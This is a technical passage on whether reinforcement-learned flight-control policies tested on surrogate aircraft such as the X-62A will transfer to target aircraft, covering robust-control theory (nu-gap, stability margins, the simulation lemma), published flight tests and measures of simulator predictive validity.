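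A pilot would handle the two vehicles almost identically. With a reaction delay of 0.2 seconds and a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second, the pilot's gain would be about 0.04. The added lags would cut the phase margin from 44 degrees to 33, and the pilot could restore it by lowering the crossover frequency to 3.2 radians per second. The crossover model then predicts a tracking error about 25 percent larger for slow movements.

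The opposite mistake is also possible. Vehicle C responds according to 100/(s − 1), so its output runs away if nobody corrects it. Two seconds after a constant command, vehicle A has reached 86 and is levelling off, while vehicle C has reached 639 and is still speeding up. But under unit feedback, their responses are

A: 100/(s + 101)

C: 100/(s + 99)

Their final values are 0.99 and 1.01, and both reach most of that value in about a hundredth of a second. An engineer who compared the uncontrolled responses would reject the better stand-in for vehicle A and accept the one that fails.

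### The nu-gap and the stability margin

The control engineer Glenn Vinnicombe devised a distance between vehicles that takes feedback into account, called the *nu-gap*. If P₁ and P₂ are the complex frequency responses of two vehicles with one input and one output, the gap is the largest value, over all frequencies, of

|P₁ − P₂| / ( √(1 + |P₁|²) · √(1 + |P₂|²) )

The measure ranges from 0 to 1. It is small at frequencies where both vehicles respond very strongly, because the denominator is large, and at frequencies where both respond very weakly, because the numerator is small. It therefore depends mostly on frequencies where the gain is near 1, where unit feedback is sensitive to error.

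The formula applies only to pairs that pass a further test, which counts how often a curve calculated from the two responses circles the origin. If a pair fails, its gap is 1. Vehicles A and C show why the test is necessary. If their gain were 0.01 instead of 100, the formula alone would still give 0.02, but unit feedback would be far too weak to stop C from running away. The pair fails the test at that gain, so its gap is 1 instead of 0.02.

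The other half of the comparison is the *stability margin* b, which depends on the controller. Bernharsson and Åström, in *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, give a definition that, for one input and one output, becomes the smallest value over all frequencies of

|1 + P·K| / ( √(1 + |K|²) · √(1 + |P|²) )

where K is the controller's frequency response. If the controller does not stabilise the vehicle, b is 0. The margin guarantees that the vehicle's gain can rise or fall by a factor of (1 + b)/(1 − b) and that the phase margin is at least 2·arcsin(b).

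The theorem that connects them is short. If a controller has margin b on one vehicle and the gap δ to another vehicle is smaller than b, the controller also stabilises the second vehicle. Its margin there, b′, satisfies

arcsin(b′) ≥ arcsin(b) − arcsin(δ)

With unit feedback, vehicle A has a margin of 0.71.

| Vehicles | Responses without feedback | Gap | Guarantee for the second vehicle | Behaviour under unit feedback |
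|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Nearly the same | 0.89 | None | B is unstable |
| A and C | Opposite | 0.02 | Stable, margin at least 0.69 | C is stable, with a margin of 0.70 |

A margin of 0.71 also means that vehicle A's gain could change by a factor of 5.8, or 15 dB, without making this controller unstable. The MUAD envelope allows only about 1.3 dB at 3 radians per second, so pilots would notice a 15 dB change at once. Yet the controller fails because of a lag that pilots would not notice. Limits based on pilots are therefore too strict for it on gain and too loose on lag, so no single safety factor would convert them.

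The calculation also accounts for the controller's gain. If the gain is ten times lower, engineers can include that reduction in the vehicle models, which become 10/(s + 1) and the same with two lags. The gap then falls to 0.34 while the margin stays at 0.71, so the theorem guarantees stability. Bernhardsson and Åström warn that the margin depends on how the inputs and outputs are scaled, and so does the gap. Engineers can learn little about whether a surrogate is close enough from a gap quoted without its scaling or without the controller's margin.

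FBSwiki's *Robust Performance* describes the nu-gap as a generalised stability margin, because a controller designed for a given margin will stabilise every vehicle within that distance. One calculation can therefore cover many possible targets. But a gap larger than the margin does not prove that the controller will fail. If vehicle B's two lags were 0.020 seconds instead of 0.025, the gap would still be about 0.85, but unit feedback would be barely stable. Vinnicombe recommended gaps below a third for reasonable robustness.

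Stability is also a low standard for a policy that has to fly accurately. *Distance measures, RS conditions and RP guarantees* (Papageorgiou and Lanzon, 2006) shows that a smaller distance between two vehicles' dynamics also guarantees a smaller difference in performance under the same controller, and extends the calculation to several ways of describing the mismatch.

Vehicles with several controls need particular care, as Bernhardsson and Åström show with a model of a distillation column. The column has two valves that affect two outputs, and its controller cancels the interaction between them. If one valve responds 20 percent too strongly and the other 20 percent too weakly, the loop remains stable, but the outputs overshoot by 500 percent. A test that varied both valves in the same direction would have missed this. An aircraft's ailerons and rudder also interact, so checking one control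 at a time could miss a similar problem in a surrogate.

### When the controller is a neural network

These guarantees, like the earlier measures of mismatch, assume that responses are proportional to commands. A neural network is usually close to linear only over a small range of observations. At a given operating condition, engineers can calculate the network's slope, which is how much each command changes with each observation, and use it as K to obtain a margin for small movements around that condition.

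For example, suppose a policy commands a roll rate of 4 degrees per second for each degree of bank error up to 5 degrees, and 20 for each degree beyond that. Many networks compute functions made of straight-line pieces, so they can produce this change in slope. The vehicle follows the command after a delay of 0.05 seconds on the surrogate and 0.15 seconds on the target. On the surrogate, the slope multiplied by the delay is at most 1.0, which is below the limit of 1.57. On the target, the product is 0.6 for small errors but 3.0 on the steeper part, which is above the limit.

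Small oscillations on the target therefore die out and large ones grow. Averaging the policy's gain over a cycle gives an approximate boundary between the two of 10 degrees either way. An engineer who calculated the margin for nearly level flight would find it ample, and gentle test flights would seem to confirm this. A strong gust or a sharp manoeuvre could still start an oscillation that the policy cannot stop.

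Engineers could instead measure the tolerance directly by adding delay between the policy and the surrogate until the policy fails. In this example, they could add about 0.34 seconds in gentle flight but only 0.03 seconds in the most violent manoeuvres. This test works for any network, but its result applies only to the manoeuvres they fly and the kind of mismatch they insert.

### What the simulation lemma guarantees

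Reinforcement learning has its own bound, the *simulation lemma*, which holds even if the vehicle and the policy are nonlinear. At each time step the policy earns a reward between 0 and R, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the *discount*. The discounted total can't exceed R/(1 − γ), which is 100R for a discount of 0.99.

Suppose the surrogate and the target give the same rewards but move between states with slightly different probabilities. Let ε be the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states, given the same state and command. A difference of ε in one step can change the later rewards by at most γ·ε·R/(1 − γ). The same loss can occur again at every later step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies the amount by 1/(1 − γ). The policy's totals on surrogate and target therefore differ by at most

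γ·ε·R / (1 − γ)²

With an error of 1 percent and a discount of 0.99, the bound is 99R. The bound therefore allows a policy with a perfect score of 100R on the surrogate to earn only 1R on the target. To keep the possible loss below 5 percent of the maximum, ε would have to be about 0.05 percent. A discount of 0.99 is not unusually high, since for a policy that acts 50 times a second, a reward loses half its weight in 1.4 seconds.

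The bound is weak partly because it counts the same loss more than once. If we follow the surrogate and target together until they first differ, and assume that the policy gets no reward on the target afterwards, the loss is at most about 50R. That still assumes every difference is as bad as a crash, whereas a controller that works well corrects small differences before they matter.

The bound can also be useless for vehicles that respond predictably. If a certain command always rolls the surrogate to 10.00 degrees and the target to 10.01, the vehicles are practically identical, but after that command neither ever reaches the other's exact state. ε is then 1, and the bound gives no useful information.

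A bound based on the distance between next states avoids this. If the surrogate's and target's next states are never more than Δ apart, and shifting the target's state by one unit never changes the policy's future reward by more than L, the bound becomes γ·L·Δ/(1 − γ). With a difference of 0.01 degrees per step and the same discount, the bound is about 2R if a degree of bank error lowers future reward by 2R because the policy quickly recovers, and about 50R if it lowers future reward by 50R. The bound therefore depends on how well the policy corrects errors on the target, which is also the subject of the nu-gap theorem. Near a stall or the ground, L can be so large that this bound guarantees nothing either.

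### Training on many vehicles

Engineers often use *domain randomisation* to make a policy tolerant of differences between vehicles. They train it on many versions of a simulator with randomly chosen masses, delays, gains and other constants. Because the policy is not fitted to one exact vehicle, a small difference between the surrogate and the target should matter less if both lie within the trained range.

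The method reduces dependence on a single model, but it can slow the policy's response. In the simple bank-angle loop, the fastest response without oscillation occurs when the gain times the delay is 1/e, or about 0.37. The gain can therefore be 7.4 with a delay of 0.05 seconds, but only 1.8 with a delay of 0.20 seconds. A policy with one fixed gain that must avoid oscillation at both delays has to use the lower gain, which makes it four times slower than necessary on the vehicle with the shorter delay.

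If the training reward favours speed and tolerates some oscillation, the policy may end up much closer to the stability limit. A gain of 7 is stable everywhere in the trained range, because 7 times the longest trained delay, 0.20 seconds, is 1.4, but it is unstable on a target with a delay of 0.23 seconds. Stability across a wide trained range is therefore weak evidence of stability just beyond it, and a test on a surrogate with a delay of 0.10 seconds would not reveal the problem.

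A target inside the range isn't always safe either, because training usually maximises the average reward. Suppose a fast policy scores 100 on 95 percent of the versions and 0 on the rest, while a cautious one scores 90 on all of them. Training would favour the fast policy because its average is 95. Rare combinations also have little effect on training. If four constants vary independently, only one version in 10,000 has all four in their worst tenth.

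Engineers also have to choose which constants to vary. A policy trained with every delay up to 0.3 seconds could still fail on a target with a slow actuator, just as the NT-33A's filters helped with added delay but not with added lag. Before relying on the method, engineers should know which of the target's features they varied, over what range, and how the policy performed in the worst versions as well as on average.

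On a programmable host, testers could fly the policy on several versions of the target, including the ones on which it did worst in simulation.

### Policies that adapt

A policy with memory can adapt to an aircraft in some of the ways a pilot does, because it receives or stores a record of recent commands and responses. If the aircraft rolls more slowly than expected after an aileron command, the policy can adjust its next command. Training rewards this kind of adaptation only if the vehicles vary, since identifying the vehicle doesn't improve performance when there is only one. A policy with memory therefore still needs training on a wide range of vehicles.

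Adaptation also takes time, and a fast loop may not allow much. Vehicle B's oscillation under unit feedback grows more than fourfold in a second, so a policy that needed a second of data to identify the lags would have to recover from an oscillation that had grown from 1 degree to more than 4.

Other policies adapt between flights, through more training. Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, wanted a policy that could repeat an expert pilot's aerobatic manoeuvres in a target aircraft for which they had little data. They substituted a simulated F-16 because it allowed unlimited practice. The policy first learned to imitate pilots' manoeuvres on the F-16. They then adjusted it to the target with a single pilot demonstration, and used reinforcement learning to adapt it when the aircraft's constants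 changed. In simulation, a policy trained on a lighter aircraft adapted quickly to a heavier one and performed the same manoeuvres without new demonstrations.

This is encouraging evidence that a surrogate can supply most of the training a policy needs, but weaker evidence that it can replace the final test. Retraining changes the policy's weights or adds a correction, so any earlier score was measured on a different controller. Engineers would have to repeat the test or show that retraining had changed the policy's commands very little.

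A policy that adapts during flight has a different problem, which it shares with pilots. Its average score on the surrogate reflects its performance after it has adapted, so a large mismatch may barely affect the score. The policy's score in its first seconds on a new vehicle, with its memory cleared, would be the counterpart of the helicopter pilots' first-run fidelity rating. Engineers could then see how well the policy copes before adapting and how long it takes to adapt.

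### What the policy commands

How much mismatch a policy encounters also depends on what it controls. Johnson and Pritchett divide flying into an *inner loop*, which moves the control surfaces to reach a commanded pitch or bank angle, and an *outer loop*, which chooses those angles to reach a speed, height or heading. A policy may handle both loops, or it may handle only the outer loop and leave the control surfaces to an autopilot designed for each aircraft.

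The mismatch is much smaller if the two autopilots respond similarly. Johnson and Pritchett gave a simulated F-16 an autopilot whose pitch and roll responses both follow 1/(s + 1)². Suppose a surrogate has this response and the target's is 20 percent slower, or 1/(1.25·s + 1)². The target then lags the surrogate by 13 degrees at 1 radian per second, but by less than 3 degrees at 0.1 radians per second. This lag would affect a policy that reverses its bank every few seconds, but would hardly affect one that changes its heading gradually.

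The crossover model mainly describes the inner loop. Johnson and Pritchett write that pilots' outer-loop behaviour has no consistent form across pilots and tasks. For example, a pilot may use the throttle to control the descent angle on one occasion and the airspeed on another. Since even the human data give no general rule, an outer-loop policy needs its own limits.

The autopilot is only a partial solution. The one in Johnson and Pritchett's simulation needs only a rough estimate of how strongly each control surface acts, because the program can measure the remaining error in the aircraft's acceleration exactly and correct for it. They note that this is difficult on a real vehicle because the measurement is noisy, so two autopilots that seem interchangeable in simulation may respond less alike in flight.

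An autopilot also cannot make an aircraft exceed its physical limits. Johnson and Pritchett's version holds back the desired motion when a control surface reaches its limit, so in a violent manoeuvre the response no longer follows the formula. A policy that often issues large commands will spend much of its time at these limits, where the surrogate and target are likely to differ most.

The autopilot cannot correct for some differences between the surrogate and the real aircraft. An aircraft whose thrust exceeds its drag by 30 percent of its weight can sustain a climb of about 17 degrees, while one with an excess of 20 percent can sustain only about 12. If the surrogate has the larger excess, a policy may learn to start its climb as late as possible before a ridge. Even if both autopilots then raised the nose in the same way and to the same angle, the policy would clear the ridge only on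 the surrogate.

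## Learned policies flown on surrogate aircraft

A flight on a surrogate shows whether a learned policy still works when moved from its training simulator to a real aircraft, but not whether it would still work when moved again to the target aircraft. Most of the published flights don't test that second move.

| Flights | Aircraft | Opponent | Move tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air combat, December 2022 | X-62A responding as an F-16 | Simulated | Simulator to surrogate |
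| Dogfights, 2023 | X-62A | Crewed F-16 | Simulator to surrogate |
| Intercepts, 2024 | L-29 jet trainer | Simulated | Simulator to stand-in aircraft |
| Missile evasion (Have Remy), 2025 | X-62A | Simulated missile | Simulator to surrogate |
| Infrared intercepts (HAVE HEAT), April 2026 | X-62A | Real T-38 jet | Simulator to surrogate |
| Drone interception, 2026 | 2.9-kilogram model aircraft | Simulated, then real | Simulator to target |
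| Uncrewed fighters, 2026 | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | Various | Possibly surrogate to target, but without a published comparison |

### An F-16 that imitated an F-16

Two programmes shared the X-62A from December 1 to 16, 2022. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that agents (software that flies the aircraft) from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme dogfought computer-generated opponents at close range. Agents from an Air Force programme fought a simulated aircraft too far away to see. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes. The agents flew for more than 17 hours in all, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy And Changing The Face Of Air Power* (2023).

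On these flights, the X-62A, itself an F-16, was imitating an F-16. In the equations for matching a roll, when the host and target have equal constants, k₁ is zero and k₂ is one, so the computer passes the aileron command through unchanged. The flights therefore barely tested the premise that the host reproduces the model. They were also an easy case for the premise that the model is accurate, because F-16s have flown since the 1970s and engineers have plenty of data on them.

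Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team had no major problems but did see some differences from the simulated results. DARPA doesn't say what they were. They could have been as minor as a slightly late roll or as serious as a tactic that stopped working, and those would have very different consequences for a policy that will be transferred to another aircraft.

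In 2023 the X-62A fought real F-16s with pilots aboard. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they closed 1,760 feet every second and would have closed 88 feet during an extra delay of 50 milliseconds.

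Kohler also reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Because the software changed along the way, the flights were not 21 trials of one controller. They show that the team could produce agents that flew safely against a real opponent. But Kohler gives no score for the fights, so the flights don't show how well any one agent would do.

Shield AI, one of the companies that built the agents, gives the most specific account of what went wrong. Its *Autonomy for the World* describes agents that learned by fighting millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly skilled opponents. To be ready for flight, an agent was expected to win more than 90 percent of the fights it began with the advantage and lose fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. Shield AI writes that one of the main lessons of the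 flights was that simulation and reality "do not match one-to-one".

Its example is an agent that approached too fast for a gunshot. Pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and engineers built the rule into the training. Shield AI doesn't publish the numbers, but suppose the rule allows a closing speed of one-tenth of the distance per second. The agent may close at 300 feet per second when it is 3,000 feet away, but it has to slow to 100 feet per second by 1,000 feet. If the aircraft then responds 0.2 seconds late to a command to break off, it travels an extra 20 feet toward its opponent. Without the rule, it might still be closing at 300 feet per second and would travel an extra 60 feet. The rule therefore makes the policy less sensitive to mismatch as well as safer.

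The simulator's physics may not have caused this fault. An agent rewarded for hits will rush in if nothing in the reward discourages it, even in a perfect simulator. Perhaps the pilots noticed only in flight because a real aircraft was ahead of them. In that case, the flights exposed an error in the reward the engineers had specified, and a more accurate simulator would have reproduced the same behavior.

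### What did Have Remy measure?

Have Remy was a 2025 project in which students at the Test Pilot School and engineers at Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles. It was designed to study the move from simulator to aircraft, unlike ACE, where dogfighting came first. The engineers trained the agents in simplified simulators with randomised dynamics, then moved the best ones to more detailed simulators. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America the hope was that the real dynamics would fall within the range of the randomised ones.

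Lockheed Martin made dozens of agents and tested at least five of them in about six live flights in the autumn. On each flight, the crew took off by hand, picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the X-62A against a simulated missile until the aircraft escaped, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit, and the crew took over to set up the next run. They completed more than 100 test points, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), which calls the transfer "robust".

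The participants who spoke to Aerospace America agreed that the method had worked. They stressed that they were not asking whether the agents avoided every missile, since in some scenarios no aircraft could have. This is a sensible choice, because an agent that escapes 60 percent of the missiles both in the simulator and in flight may have transferred perfectly, or it may have escaped different missiles for different reasons, and we can't tell which from the totals.

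A better measurement would pair each flight with a simulation of the same agent in the same scenario. Engineers could then count how often the outcomes agree, and measure how far the flight paths diverge and how much the missile's closest distance differs. Lockheed Martin seems to have had the means to do this. Its engineers recreated in the simulator the behaviour they had seen in flight, and tried out algorithms that monitor how well an agent's flying matches its simulated performance. But neither account gives a result from those algorithms, or a threshold for calling the transfer a success. The published evidence is that experienced people watched the agents and saw roughly what they expected.

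A fighter pilot on the project said that the agents mostly rolled over and pulled, or weaved, as a pilot would. But once, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose away, lifting the crew out of their seats. The students had watched the agents in a detailed simulator beforehand, so it would be useful to know whether this manoeuvre had appeared there too. If it had, it is good evidence of transfer, however strange it felt. If it appeared only in flight, the agent might have been responding to something it hadn't met in training.

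Have Remy's evidence is stronger because the engineers chose the agents by their simulated performance, before any of them flew. If they had flown all the dozens of candidates and reported on the five that did best in the air, the flights would have shown only that some agents transfer.

### Flights with a real sensor

HAVE HEAT, the programme behind the April 2026 infrared intercepts, replaced the early agents' perfect information with data from a live sensor. A pod on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 by its heat, and an agent used the tracks to fly into an attack position. The agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

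This makes the test conditions considerably closer to those of real use. An infrared sensor detects direction well but doesn't measure distance directly, and it can lose its target, so the agent had to act on estimates that were sometimes poor. The evidence is weaker because Lockheed Martin doesn't report how many intercepts the agent attempted, so 27 could be all of them or half. It also doesn't compare the flights with the earlier simulations.

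Two years earlier, the company had made a stronger claim about an L-29, a small jet trainer that the University of Iowa operates. In Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024), a professor at the university says that the complete system did "even better in live flight than in simulation". The agent commanded heading, speed and altitude and left the control surfaces to other software, so it faced only the milder mismatch that comes with high-level commands.

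Better performance in flight than in simulation is still a mismatch between the simulator and the aircraft. Engineers don't know the cause until they investigate, and the same cause might make a policy perform worse than predicted on the next aircraft. The L-29 may have turned more tightly than its model, for example, or the virtual opponent may have been easier to beat when real winds moved the L-29 around. Without figures, we can't tell whether the difference was larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

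### A small interceptor that published its failures

The most informative flight study of a learned policy used a model aircraft with a 1.7-metre wingspan. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a neural network trained to chase down other drones using a camera in the aircraft's nose. The network moves the control surfaces and throttle directly, bypassing the autopilot. The policy went straight from the simulator to the aircraft it was meant for, so there was no surrogate for the aircraft itself.

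In the first flights, the interceptor had trouble keeping a moving drone in view, and when an attempt failed, the researchers could not tell whether the camera software or the policy was at fault. They then replaced the target with a surrogate, an imaginary drone that a computer drew into the camera's view at the place and size a real one would have. This removed the problem of detection but kept the real interceptor, the real air and the rest of the software.

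Once perception was no longer a possible cause, the researchers could find the faults in the control of the aircraft. The policy had trained on data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but the scripts on the aircraft supplied it only 10 to 20 times a second. Between updates, the policy acts on old data. Waiting for the next update makes the data 50 milliseconds old on average at 10 updates a second and 10 milliseconds old at 50, so the slower scripts added about 12 to 40 milliseconds of delay. That is close to the lag that changed how people flew in the Delft experiments, but it came from a few lines of code rather than from the aircraft. The researchers had randomised the aircraft's weight and aerodynamics by up to 30 percent, but that doesn't prepare a policy for this delay.

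Another fault came from giving an earlier version of the policy the time since the start of the chase as an input. In training this number stayed small because each chase soon ended. In flight, the policy ran continuously while a pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the number grew far beyond anything in training and the policy became unpredictable. The researchers removed the input.

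Once a policy had succeeded against a stationary imaginary drone, they stopped developing new ones and flew it in increasingly realistic tests.

| Opponent | Attempts | Successes | 95 percent interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary imaginary drone | 6 | 5 | 36 to almost 100 percent |
| Moving imaginary drone | 8 | 4 | 16 to 84 percent |
| Real drone, manoeuvring | 6 | 3 | 12 to 88 percent |

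The intervals, which treat the attempts as independent, are wide because there were only a handful of flights. In the simulator, the policy caught 83 percent of drones when it started behind them and 47 percent when it approached at 45 degrees. The results against the moving imaginary drone are compatible with either figure, so those flights could not have revealed even a large loss of performance between simulator and aircraft.

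The three successes against the real drone were also judged by a looser standard. Against the moving imaginary drone, a success meant passing within 3 metres. Against the real one, pilots took over to prevent a collision, and the drone's flight recorder failed 17 seconds after launch, so the researchers estimated the distances from video. The estimates were 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, none of which meets the 3-metre standard. The researchers think the aircraft probably came closer than estimated in two of the three cases, which may well be true.

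The way the policy flew is better evidence of transfer than its score. Both in the simulator and in flight, it swung its rudder from side to side, more strongly when it estimated the target was far away, and throttled back when it had lost track of the target for a while. The rudder movements are a good test because nobody has fully explained them, so the researchers would have had no reason to tune the simulator to produce them.

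After the flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues found that the simulator had mixed up two frames of reference, which made turning about twice as hard for the simulated aircraft as it should have been. The policy had still caught real drones, and they take this as a sign that it is robust. That seems right, but it also means that a policy's success on a real aircraft is poor evidence that the simulator was accurate. If engineers had treated these flights as validation of the simulator, they would have gone on to evaluate the next policy with the same error in the physics.

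The team trained more than 120 policies and reports only on the one that succeeded in flight, so the study shows that such a transfer is possible but not how often it succeeds.

### Has anything made the second move?

Surrogate testing has a precedent in conventional software. In July 2011, a US Navy F/A-18 landed on the carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower* with its pilot's hands off the controls, guided by software and equipment meant for the X-47B, an uncrewed, tailless jet. In July 2013, the X-47B itself landed twice on another carrier, the *George H.W. Bush*, then broke off a third approach after a fault in one of its navigation computers.

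The software therefore transferred successfully from the F/A-18 to the X-47B. But the F/A-18 was not an in-flight simulator, so it still handled like an F/A-18. It could test whether the software found the moving deck, communicated with the ship and followed the right path down. It could not test how the X-47B would respond to the commands, which was where the two aircraft differed most. The Navy learned that from the X-47B's own flights, including arrested landings ashore, before attempting a full landing on the carrier.

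The nearest equivalent for learned policies is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. The two jets are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. Companies have tested software for them on several other aircraft. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes the company's older MQ-20 Avenger as a routine "CCA surrogate", and Shield AI (2026) uses similar words for the BQM-177A, a target drone. Neither is programmed to respond like a CCA, so as surrogates they resemble the F/A-18 of 2011 more than the X-62A.

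Shield AI's Hivemind has flown both surrogates and Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that it flew the BQM-177A, the MQ-20 and two Airbus aircraft. It scored a simulated kill while flying the MQ-20 in June 2025. In February 2026 it flew the YFQ-44A and completed every test point, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). Stassis's *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026) reports that by November it was flying CCAs in formation and using beyond-visual-range combat tactics.

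This is the closest thing to a surrogate-to-target result, but Hivemind is a family of software that Shield AI adapts to each aircraft, so the shared name doesn't show that the same learned policy flew on both. The company says it uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", but its YFQ-44A announcement doesn't specify which parts of the software were learned, or whether any of them had flown on a surrogate unchanged. The test points covered integration, changes to the mission in flight and "initial operational behaviors", which are very different from a dogfight. Anduril's own statement, reposted by MilitaryLeak (2026), says that simulations and ground tests with the real hardware built confidence.

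The YFQ-42A's first flight with outside autonomy software, also in February 2026, used a Collins Aerospace product called Sidekick. A person on the ground sent commands for more than four hours, and General Atomics says the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy". The company gives no accuracy figure for the flight, and no earlier figure from the MQ-20 for comparison.

The link between a crewed fighter and its uncrewed partner also moved from a surrogate to the real aircraft. In 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, and in October 2026 an F-22 took control of a YFQ-44A (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). The MQ-20 again seems to have been useful as a surrogate for the part it shares with the YFQ-44A.

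As of December 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of how a learned policy performed on a surrogate and how it performed on either CCA. Neither company's announcement mentions the agents from the X-62A, the L-29 or the VENOM F-16s. Without a comparison, outsiders can't use the CCA flights as evidence that surrogate tests of learned policies predict performance on the real aircraft. The lack of published results doesn't mean that the transfer failed, since the aircraft are new (the YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025) and the Air Force has obvious reasons to keep the numbers to itself.

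In 2023 the X-62A flew a computed model of the Fury, and a real Fury now exists. Engineers could partly check the surrogate without a learned policy by giving the real aircraft the same command for a 90-degree turn and comparing the two responses, after allowing for design changes since then. This would test both the model and the X-62A's imitation of it, and a good match would make a later result with a learned policy much easier to believe.

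Engineers keep using surrogates after the real aircraft has arrived. Ryan (2026) reports in *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* that the Navy used an MQ-20 in September 2026 to show that software could turn a human planner's mission into instructions for an autonomous aircraft. How the aircraft rolls matters little in a test of whether the instructions reach it.

### What the test conditions left out

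The fourth premise of a surrogate test is that the test conditions cover the conditions of use. Air combat tests can't meet this premise, because no one will fire live missiles at a crewed X-62A, so evaluators have to judge which omissions matter.

In Have Remy, the aircraft was real and the missile was simulated. If engineers use the same missile model in training and in flight, the flight can't reveal errors in that model. Suppose the simulated missile loses track too easily when an aircraft turns across its path. The agent will learn in training to make that turn whenever it can. When it does the same in flight, the simulated missile will lose track again, and the flight will look like a successful transfer. The agent's control of the aircraft will have transferred, but the tactic would still fail against a real missile.

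In late 2026 a YFQ-42A fired a real AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. HAVE HEAT and the 2023 dogfights are better in this respect because the opponents were real aircraft, but those opponents were still taking part in a test and flew within its rules.

Those rules also keep the policy out of some of the conditions in which it will have to work. Shield AI lists two grounds for calling off a fight on the X-62A: descending below 10,000 feet, or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The air at 10,000 feet is about 26 percent thinner than at sea level, so at the same true airspeed, a given aileron deflection turns the aircraft about 35 percent more forcefully at sea level. This raises the loop gain in fast motions by 2.6 dB. An aircraft's own control system normally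 compensates for the difference. A policy that moves the surfaces directly must have learned to compensate, and flights above 10,000 feet cannot confirm that it has.

Tests also tend to start and end at convenient points. The Have Remy crews set up each run by hand and took over when it finished, and the interceptor's pilots pointed it at the target before switching the policy on. In training, van Hamersveld and colleagues' policy only flew chases that stopped when the interceptor reached the drone, so it had no practice at what comes after a success. In flight, the policy kept running after the interceptor had flown through the imaginary drone, and it threw the aircraft into a violent turn to get the drone back in view. An uncrewed aircraft needs something other than an onboard pilot to take over at that moment, and a surrogate test in which a pilot always takes over does not show how well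 the substitute will work.

Kohler reports that the X-62A's safety pilots never had to use the safety switch in the 2023 dogfights. This is reassuring, but there were too few flights to rule out a policy that occasionally needs rescuing. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with the same software, a policy that needed rescuing on one flight in ten would have had an 11 percent chance of getting through them without a rescue. The X-62A also has automatic safety trips, and Kohler doesn't report how often they ended a fight. If the target aircraft has nobody on board, each safety trip should count as a failure unless that aircraft has an equivalent system that can recover it automatically.

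Engineers can build some of that protection into the software. In April 2026, alongside HAVE HEAT, the Test Pilot School tested rules on the X-62A that stop an agent from breaking limits set by its users, according to Kohler's account of the flights. With such rules in place, the controller under test is the policy and the rules together. If the target aircraft climbs more slowly than the surrogate, a minimum-altitude rule has to intervene sooner, and it may override the policy for much of a fight even if it rarely did so on the surrogate.

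## How well scores on a surrogate predict scores on the target

Few published flights of learned policies let anyone compare surrogate scores with target scores. Robotics researchers have more data, because they can run the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot. They use the results to measure *predictive validity*, which is how well scores on the surrogate predict scores on the target. Predictive validity is different from physical likeness, and in some experiments, making a simulator look more like reality made its predictions worse.

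A surrogate score can support a claim about a policy's absolute score on the target, the ranking of several policies, or how a policy will fail. Someone deciding whether to deploy a robot needs the absolute score. A developer choosing between two versions needs only the ranking, and an engineer repairing a policy needs to know what makes it fail. A simulator that lowers every policy's success rate by 30 points gives the wrong absolute scores but still ranks the policies correctly.

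### Measures of agreement

To measure how well a surrogate predicts absolute scores, researchers can report the average size of the error. They can also average the signed errors, which shows whether the surrogate is too easy or too hard on average, but large errors in opposite directions cancel.

The most common measure is the *Pearson correlation* r, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line. It doesn't measure whether the absolute scores match, so r is 1 even for a simulator that scores every policy 30 points too low. It also depends on which policies the researchers include. Suppose each surrogate score equals the real score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the policies' real scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, r is about 0.93. If the policies are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points,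 r is about 0.45, although the surrogate is just as accurate. Researchers can therefore easily get a high correlation by adding a few very bad policies to a study.

*Spearman correlation* uses only the order of the policies, so it ignores how much their real success rates differ. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed a measure that includes these differences, the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy, it finds the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these maximums over all the policies.

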